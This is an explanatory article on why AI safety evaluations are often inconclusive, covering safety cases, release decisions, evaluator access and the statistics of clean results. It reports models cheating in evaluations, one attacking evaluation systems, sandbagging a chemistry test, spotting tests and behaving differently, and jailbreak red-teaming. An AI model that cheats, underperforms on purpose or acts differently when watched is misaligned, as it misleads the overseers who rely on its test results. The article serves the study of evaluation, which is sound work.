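# Inconclusive Safety Evaluations in AI Safety Cases and Regulatory Decisions

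## Safety tests, safety cases and release decisions

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a systematic test of whether the model could do serious harm, either on its own or through someone's misuse. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments and independent organisations run some of their own. The results inform the decision to release the model, release it with stronger safeguards, hold it back or later withdraw it. Quite often an evaluation is inconclusive, meaning that its result, or the lack of one, leaves open the safety question it was meant to answer. The test may be too small or too short, it may measure the wrong thing, or it may be unfinished on the day of the decision.

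Most of these tests concern frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do varied tasks, such as writing an essay, repairing a computer program and answering questions about chemistry. Many can also work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers do not program these abilities individually. They discover what a model can do after they have trained it, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, and safety tests are a large part of that discovery.

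### The main kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. The simplest form is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it; they typically got half the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. Scale keeps the questions private, because a model trained on them would score well without having the skill. Benchmark scores are easy to get and compare, but they fall well short of showing what somebody could make in a laboratory. Other capability tests therefore set longer and more realistic tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested seven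 models on multi-step cyber-attacks against two simulated networks, one of many exercises listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*.

A human uplift trial measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In the basic design, a randomised experiment, researchers might take sixty people with no laboratory training and split them at random into two equal groups. Both groups would have the internet, but only one would have the model. Everyone would attempt the same harmless procedure, chosen because it resembles a step in making a pathogen. If 12 of the 30 people with the model succeed and 6 of the 30 without it do, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 40%. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (AISI's former name) described the purpose of such studies as a grounded estimate of the "counterfactual impact" of models on bad actors, meaning the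 difference between a world with the model and one without it. These trials need many participants and a lot of time, which makes them hard to fit into a company's launch schedule.

Red-teaming of safeguards is an organised attempt to get past a model's defences. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate filters over what users type and what the model answers. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets harmful content out of the model despite these defences. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks are much more serious because a person planning an attack would need answers to many questions and could not search for a new jailbreak each time. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that generates universal jailbreaks against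 even the best-defended systems.

A less technical example comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, whose investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They tried to plan an attack with an explosive device on two of the chatbots and an attack on the electrical grid on the other two. The investigators met some resistance from all four, such as refusals and suspended accounts, but *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (MeriTalk, 2026) reported that they still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that its own trials were too few for statistical significance and that the results gave no basis for comparing the four. The tests therefore showed that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they do.

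Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Testers usually build a simulated workplace in which the model has a job and an opportunity to misbehave, then read through what it did. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in such simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. Earlier that year AISI had also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. These tests produce a rate of misconduct in an artificial setting, but they don't show how well that rate carries over to real use.

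### What a safety case is

None of these tests is enough on its own to decide whether a model is safe to use. Someone has to explain why a 67% score or a failed jailbreak means that people can use the model safely. A safety case is one format for that explanation. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Safety cases are much older than modern AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following set design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail.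 A safety case requires the developer to do that thinking. The format later spread to aerospace, defence and autonomous vehicles.

A common way to write one has three parts. The claim is a statement, true or false, about the system. The evidence consists of test results and other established facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. For an imaginary model called Alder, a very short safety case might read:

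- Claim: Alder, offered as a chat service, cannot give a person without training in chemistry the help they would need to make a nerve agent.
- Argument: Anyone who gave that help would have to be able to do certain related but harmless tasks, so a model that fails those tasks cannot give it.
- Evidence: Alder failed all 40 of the tasks, even after further training meant to make it succeed.

This is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it is not capable enough to do the harm. The second line is the hardest to support. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists five conditions for such an argument to work, and each needs its own evidence. A red team must have identified the ways in which a user or the model itself could cause the harm. A model that fails the harmless tasks, which the paper calls proxy tasks, must be unable to cause the harm in any of those ways.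 The further training must bring out what the model can do. The model must remain incapable as its developer modifies it after release. Finally, the red team must be about as inventive as the people who will use the model. The paper admits that this last condition is hard to show, because users build their own software around a model, known as scaffolding, and a red team is unlikely to find the best version of it.

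A full safety case also states how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model and set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. No test described above could measure a probability that small, so the case has to argue from a few dozen failed tasks to the conclusion that the risk is within the limit.

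A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer can argue that safeguards will stop misuse, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Which tests matter depends on the argument. Capability tests and uplift trials support the argument from inability, red-teaming supports the argument from safeguards, and alignment tests support the argument from the model's own conduct.

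Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only one step among many. The AI cases they reviewed rest mostly on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour at the time of release and found none. That is a fair description, though some of the difference comes from the technology, since engineers design an engine to a specification and nobody has a specification for everything a frontier model can do. Whatever the reason, if a case for an AI model relies more on tests than a case for an engine does, an inconclusive test weakens it more.

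Work on a safety case continues after release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats the case as an ongoing process, which the developer has to revisit as capabilities change and people find new jailbreaks. A good case also records what remains unknown.

### From a test result to a release decision

Most large developers have written safety frameworks, also called frontier safety policies, that set out what they will do if a test goes badly. These became a mainstream practice after governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)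 describes capability tests as the dominant method of measuring risk and thresholds as the means of escalation, because a model that crosses a threshold gets more scrutiny and more protection.

A framework applies to a whole company, while a safety case concerns one system. The two can work together, since an obvious central claim for a safety case is that the model is below every threshold in the framework. Buhl and colleagues add that the case must then justify the thresholds. Showing that a developer has followed its own policy does not show that the policy is strict enough.

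In outline, staff test the model before release, often in several versions as training goes on, and compare the results with the thresholds. If the model is below them, the ordinary safeguards are enough. If it is above, the developer has to add stronger ones, and red-teamers try to break those. After the findings are written up and reviewed, the company's leadership decides whether to release the model. Buhl and colleagues would like the developer to write a safety case, an independent third party to review it, and a board of directors or a regulator to base the decision on it. They also allow for review inside the company, in which case one organisation can write the safety case, review it and make the decision. Some laws now require testing or reporting, but much of the process remains voluntary.

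Developers usually publish a system card around the day they release a model. This long document describes the model, its safeguards and its safety tests, and often explains the decision to release it. It developed from the shorter model card, which gives a model's purpose, training data and benchmark scores. The company that wants to sell the model writes the system card, which is most outsiders' main source on what the tests found.

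### Who runs the tests

The developer does most of the testing. It has the model first, knows it best and can test versions that nobody else sees. It also has the most to lose from a bad result, which is the main reason to have others test the model too.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says AISI's findings have helped companies strengthen safeguards and make deployment decisions. However, AISI depends on those companies for early access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and said this was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

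The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* that by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an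 eighth of its British counterpart's.

Private evaluators make up the rest. METR, a non-profit organisation, measures how well models can work on their own, and Apollo Research concentrates on whether they deceive or scheme against the people who use them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, most of them done in partnership with the developer. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models. It can also test a model after release without the developer's help, as it did with several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Before release, evaluators depend on the developer for access, and the Associated Press notes that the large companies can limit that access or choose not to use outside evaluators.

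### Results, decisions and public statements

Because different people test, decide and announce, these acts are easy to confuse. AISI has tried to prevent this from the start. techUK (2024), a British trade association, told its members that the institute did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe". AISI reports its findings, and the company decides whether to release the system.

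Suppose the testers had time for only 25 of the 40 tasks before Alder's launch date, and Alder failed all 25. The test showed that Alder cannot do those tasks under those conditions, but not whether it can do the other 15. The company could then release Alder, wait two weeks for the remaining tasks, or treat the model as dangerous in the meantime. The right choice depends on the 25 failures, but also on how bad a mistake would be and who would suffer from it. In public, the company could truthfully say, "Our tests found no sign that Alder can help to make a nerve agent." Many readers would take this to mean "Alder cannot help to make a nerve agent", which goes well beyond the evidence. Whether the company describes the result accurately is separate from whether it releases the model, since it could delay the release and still overstate the result, or describe the result exactly and release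 the model anyway.

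## Five ways a safety evaluation can be inconclusive

The same evaluation result can be conclusive for one safety question and inconclusive for another. For example, GAO's covert trials of four chatbots settled whether the safeguards could fail, but not how often.

A null result is a test result that shows no effect or no safety failure. The term doesn't specify how much the result proves. For example, Alder failed all 40 chemistry tasks, which is a null result. It shows that Alder can't do those tasks under test conditions, but it doesn't show on its own whether Alder can help a novice make a nerve agent.

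A pass or a fail is a result judged by a rule set beforehand. Suppose the developer had decided that Alder passes if it completes fewer than five tasks. Alder completed none, so it passes, but the pass means little if it got its answers wrong on purpose. A fail can mean just as little, because a model may break a rule in a test but follow it in real use. A test can therefore return a clear pass or fail and still be inconclusive. Someone also has to decide how strong the evidence must be to settle the question, and it makes sense to require stronger evidence when the possible harm is a pandemic.

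Inconclusive evaluations fall into five kinds. The practical reason for telling them apart is that they have different cures.

### Too little data

Sometimes a test measures the right thing, but with so few trials or participants that the result fits a safe model about as well as a dangerous one. More trials solve this problem, but they cost money and use computing time. The AI Security Institute has therefore released optstop, a tool that lets testers keep an evaluation running where the uncertainty is high and stop it where the estimates are already precise or stable.

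### Doubtful validity

A test is valid if it measures what its designers meant it to measure. A model can undermine a test's validity by recognising the test and behaving differently, by cheating, or by deliberately doing badly. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and doing badly on purpose makes it look less capable. Recognising the test can distort the result in either direction.

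Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, describes it as a challenge to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all rely on such tests. In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that its own tests have this weakness. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company finds that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. More capable models notice tools that return inconsistent answers, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. OpenAI concluded that it could overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

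*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they were more likely to write in their reasoning that they were being tested. Depending on the model, they wrote this in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

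The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when they thought it was about prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads, and the model should ignore it. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a prompt injection will presumably ignore the warning too. In a further experiment, telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Failing this test was therefore weak evidence of how a model treats warnings in real use. The researchers could match test situations to real ones only roughly, and the sample of six models was small.

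An experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment built to tempt it into cheating, then added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The two findings may also conflict less than they appear to, because the added line told the model something about what the test measured, in addition to telling it that it was being tested.

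Evaluation awareness reportedly made an outside evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 inconclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists Apollo Research among the external testers. According to published accounts, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested that the results would not mean much. If so, Apollo's work is not evidence for or against the model's safety.

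Anthropic could investigate further because it has access to the model's internals. A discussion thread started by Ivanov reproduces a passage in which the company describes suppressing an internal signal linked to recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate higher than that of Claude Opus 4.5 and lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, both measured without the suppression. This gives a rough idea of how much recognising tests had lowered the measured rate, though only for one signal and one set of tests. An outside evaluator cannot repeat the experiment without the same access.

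Later disclosures have been less helpful on this point. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported internal evidence in 43% of its automated audit transcripts that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers know that the audit is distorted but can't correct for it.

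Cheating is a separate problem, since a model can cheat whether or not it thinks it is in a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. In AISI's cyber tests, a model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and some hacking is allowed. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and every model it had checked had tried to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because AISI found the attempts using another AI model, which may have missed some.

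A configuration error made one of the tests impossible to solve. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

Asking the models about their cheating afterwards did not help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left no sign of it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the published figures. If they are right, the cheating attempts created a lot of work but did not make those evaluations inconclusive.

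Some cheating barely changes a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. After improving its detection method, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in the model's best result as a single agent. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

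A model's general tendency to cheat is much harder to estimate, because the rate depends heavily on the test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, recorded a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The same model cheated about 30% of the time on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped build.

The most worrying possibility in a test of dangerous abilities is that the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Quartz describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model about to take a chemistry test read in its instructions that high-scoring models would not be released. It then answered six of the ten questions wrong on purpose, so anyone who saw only the score would have underestimated its knowledge of chemistry.

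Running the same test more often doesn't fix these problems. OpenAI mainly responds by making tests more realistic, which it will have to do again for each generation of models. It has also begun to track the gap between tests and real use, but this requires records of real use, and few exist before a first release. Cheating can be addressed more directly by closing the loophole and repeating the task. Anthropic did this for 11 suspect BrowseComp answers from a team of agents, and 8 were still correct after it blocked the leaks.

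### A scale that no longer discriminates

A capability test is inconclusive when it is too easy for the model, just as a school arithmetic test cannot distinguish a good mathematician from a great one because both get full marks. A score can help to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model still fails the hard tasks, but not if it succeeds at nearly all of them. The model may then have the dangerous ability, or it may only be good enough to do well on the test.

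Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy required stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 4, for models that could do AI research with a certain degree of independence. The company had set benchmark thresholds in advance, and a model that scored below them could easily be judged to lack this ability. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the thresholds, but this did not prove that it had the ability, because the thresholds were designed only to rule it out. Anthropic then ruled it out mainly on its impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of its own employees. Longer and harder tasks would make the benchmarks informative again, and the company said that it might build some, but it also expected to depend more on expert judgement.

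METR ran into a related difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need for them. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon, for example, would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

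GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the model's time horizon with them excluded and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
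|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range where METR's tasks give reliable results. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

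METR's difficulties extended beyond this model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), says that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### A test stopped before completion

An evaluation can be inconclusive because it is unfinished, as Alder's was on launch day, when its developer had completed 25 of 40 tasks. The completed part may be sound but still a poor guide to the rest. Testers are likely to run quick automated tasks first and leave slow ones, such as trials with human participants, until later, so the missing results may be the ones that matter most. Finishing the test solves this problem. Testers who expect a deadline can also run comparable tasks in random order, so that whatever they complete is a fair sample.

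Deadlines are a particular problem for outside evaluators. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that independent evaluators previously had about five weeks to test a model before its release. AISI, whose 2026 test of Claude Fable 5 was short, warns that faster release cycles may leave too little time for the checks needed for a reliable result. One of those checks is reading transcripts by hand, so too little time can also put a test's validity in doubt.

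Standard evaluations also cap the computing power an AI agent can use in a single run. The AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changed the capability it measured and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. Some models that appear to have failed a task may only have reached the cap.

Restricted access can leave an evaluation inconclusive even if evaluators have more time. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it could not see their full reasoning. METR had the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version of the model, but still could not check whether training was teaching models to hide misconduct better. METR considers this check impossible in an ordinary pre-release test because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It therefore says it could become more concerned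 if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have either improved or learned to evade detection.

### A test not run, or not published

If a developer refuses access altogether, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to do with AISI for some new models in 2026, the outside test never starts. This counts as an inconclusive evaluation because anyone deciding whether to use the model faces the same open question as after a test that gave no clear answer. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether nobody ran a test or a company ran one and kept it to itself.

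The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Only nine of those results were available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

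These figures are good evidence of what the companies published but not of what they tested, because they could have tested any of the 813 models privately, with good results or bad. The count also goes back to 2021, three years before the Seoul summit made safety frameworks common, so the 3.6% average may not describe what the same companies do now. Still, a customer or regulator who relied on public documents would have had no safety result for most of these models.

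Contracts can keep results private too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

If a test result exists, the obvious remedy is to publish it. If not, someone has to run the test, and outsiders can do this if they have access to the model. For example, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, one of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count. They made a preliminary finding that it trails the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

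### When one test has several faults

METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol began with cheating, so the case could equally well come under doubtful validity. One way to decide is to consider fixing each fault separately. If METR closed every loophole and repeated the tasks, Sol would have to solve the long ones without cheating or fail them. If it failed, the estimate would stay near 11 hours, and the existing scale might be good enough. If it succeeded, the estimate would exceed the scale, and METR would need longer tasks. If METR instead added longer tasks but left the loopholes open, it would have the same trouble scoring the new results.

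METR would therefore have to deal with the cheating before it could find out how far the scale falls short. Discarding the suspect runs doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves too little data on long tasks. The five kinds of inconclusiveness are best understood as faults that can occur together in one test, and trying to fix one can cause another.

Apollo's missing assessment of Opus 4.6 is easier to classify. The main problem was that the model recognised the tests, rather than a lack of time. More weeks with the same tests would have produced more results of the same doubtful value, so extra time would have helped only if Apollo had used it to build tests that the model did not recognise.

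When a test is inconclusive, other evidence can sometimes answer the wider question. METR trusted none of its three figures for Sol, but it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Its conclusion therefore depended on the quality of that evidence, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI.

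## What a test that finds no danger can show

A clean result, in which testers find no danger, is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would be less likely than a safe one to produce it. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of a clean result if the model is safe, divided by the probability of a clean result if the model is dangerous. If the ratio is 1, both kinds of model are equally likely to produce the result, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether the model is safe.

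Alder, the imaginary chat model, failed all 40 of its chemistry tasks. Suppose a model unable to help with a nerve agent has a 95% chance of failing all 40, and a model able to help has a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying the odds that a model is safe before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who had thought Alder equally likely to be safe or dangerous should now put the odds that it is safe at 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

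The 5% is the weak point in this calculation. Suppose instead that half of all dangerous models would recognise the test and answer wrongly on purpose. A dangerous model would then have a 52.5% chance of failing all 40 tasks. With the same answers from Alder, the ratio would fall to 1.8, and the same person should be only 64% sure that Alder is safe.

Testers can estimate how a dangerous model would perform on a test by running the test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is without a positive control. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the dangerous ability. A positive control can still mislead, because the model under test may recognise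 the test even if the reference model did not.

### The rule of three

A simpler calculation needs no assumption about what a dangerous model would do. It asks how high the failure rate could be if a number of trials produced no failures. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each trial and *n* the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

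(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 1%. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, the upper bound is 0.57%, which still allows for 5,700 harmful answers to a million such prompts.

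A 95% upper bound means that a model with a true rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. It is often misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what was known before the test. A clean run cannot distinguish a true rate of zero from one just under the bound.

### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

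The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. Suppose red-teamers attack a model's safeguards for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.003 per hour. A claim of this size was part of the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Suppose the true rate is a tenth of that, 0.0003 an hour. The testers would then have had a 74% chance of finding nothing. Once the model is public, attackers might spend a total of 10,000 hours on it. They would find three universal jailbreaks on average and have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − e^(−3)).

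To hold the attackers' chance of success to 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.0000051 breaks an hour. Showing this would take roughly 584,000 hours of testing without a break (3 divided by the rate), or about 290 years for one full-time tester. A model that meets this standard would have a 99.5% chance of getting through the original 1,000 hours without a break, compared with 74% for the model that attackers will almost certainly break. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.3, so a clean result from those 1,000 hours is very weak evidence that a model meets the standard.

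The 1,000 hours without success are still good evidence that the safeguards are not as weak as ones that fail within hours. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release, the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. If testers of the same skill could break a model every ten hours on average, they would have practically no chance of going 1,000 hours without success.

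All these figures are based on the assumption that each hour is an independent attempt with the same chance of success, which real red-teaming breaks in several ways.

A tester learns how the safeguards react and uses this in the next attempt, so each hour of work builds on the earlier ones. If 25 people each work for 40 hours, the team has spent 1,000 hours, but nobody has worked longer than 40. None of them would have time to develop an attack that takes 200 hours, and a more patient attacker could still find it. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign, in which each attempt draws on the last, as one trial. The team has then run 25 trials, which puts an upper bound of 11% on the chance that a new 40-hour campaign succeeds but gives no bound for longer campaigns.

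The result also depends on the testers' skill. Suppose one person in 100 could find a universal jailbreak in the time available. A team of 25 people picked at random would have a 78% chance of including nobody that good, while 1,000 attackers would include about ten. Developers do not pick red-teamers at random, which improves the odds, but some attackers may still be more skilled than the team. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a misuse test that finds no danger counts as evidence of safety only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state. Access that attackers lack, such as to a version of the model without safety training, can give evaluators an advantage as long as nobody steals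 the model.

Attackers also adapt as new methods appear. A red team that finished in January 2026 could not have used Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that the AI Security Institute published in February. The developer can also suspend accounts and repair safeguards, which could bring the attackers' chance below 95%. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast of when a jailbreak will appear, but it shows how little 1,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak would prove, even if every hour were independent.

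### How rare a danger a clean test can exclude

In a July 2026 paper, Kaur of APIsec Research Labs extends this reasoning to safety tests in general. In reply to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, Kaur argues that a benchmark's value depends on how often the harm occurs, and that developers can calculate this value before they run the test.

The calculation compares two models, one with an unacceptable failure rate and one with half that rate. The table shows the likelihood ratio in each case if AdvBench's 520 prompts produce no failures, and how many prompts without a failure would be needed for a ratio of 10. Kaur uses the inverse ratio, so 1.3 in the table appears as 0.77 in the paper.

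| Failure rate of the worse model | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 | 460,514 |

A modest benchmark gives good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot even double the odds of safety when the failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. How much a clean run must raise the odds of safety depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be, which the test does not measure.

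The mathematics is simple, as Kaur admits, and the main conclusion still holds if the assumptions change. For example, if the better model never failed, the number of prompts needed would fall by about half, which makes little difference when the shortfall is a hundredfold. The larger uncertainty is in the failure rates, which Kaur assumes. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is too rare for a benchmark to detect.

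The paper's abstract says that, for common enough harms, a clean run outweighs a single reproduced failure. This claim is less impressive than it looks, because both results can be evidence that the tested model is the better of two candidates. Suppose the worse model fails on 1% of prompts and the better one on 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, the worse model should give about five harmful answers and the better one two or three, so a run with only one harmful answer suggests the better model. A clean run is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. If the better model fails half as often as the worse one, the two results of a 520-prompt test conflict, with the clean run the stronger, only when the worse model's rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur explains in the body of the paper that a single failure can favor either model depending on the failure rates, but leaves this out of the abstract.

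The comparison also matters less for the most serious dangers, where the question is usually whether anyone can get the model to produce something like instructions for a nerve agent. One reproduced success shows that someone can, and Kaur agrees that a test with no successes provides little evidence that no one can.

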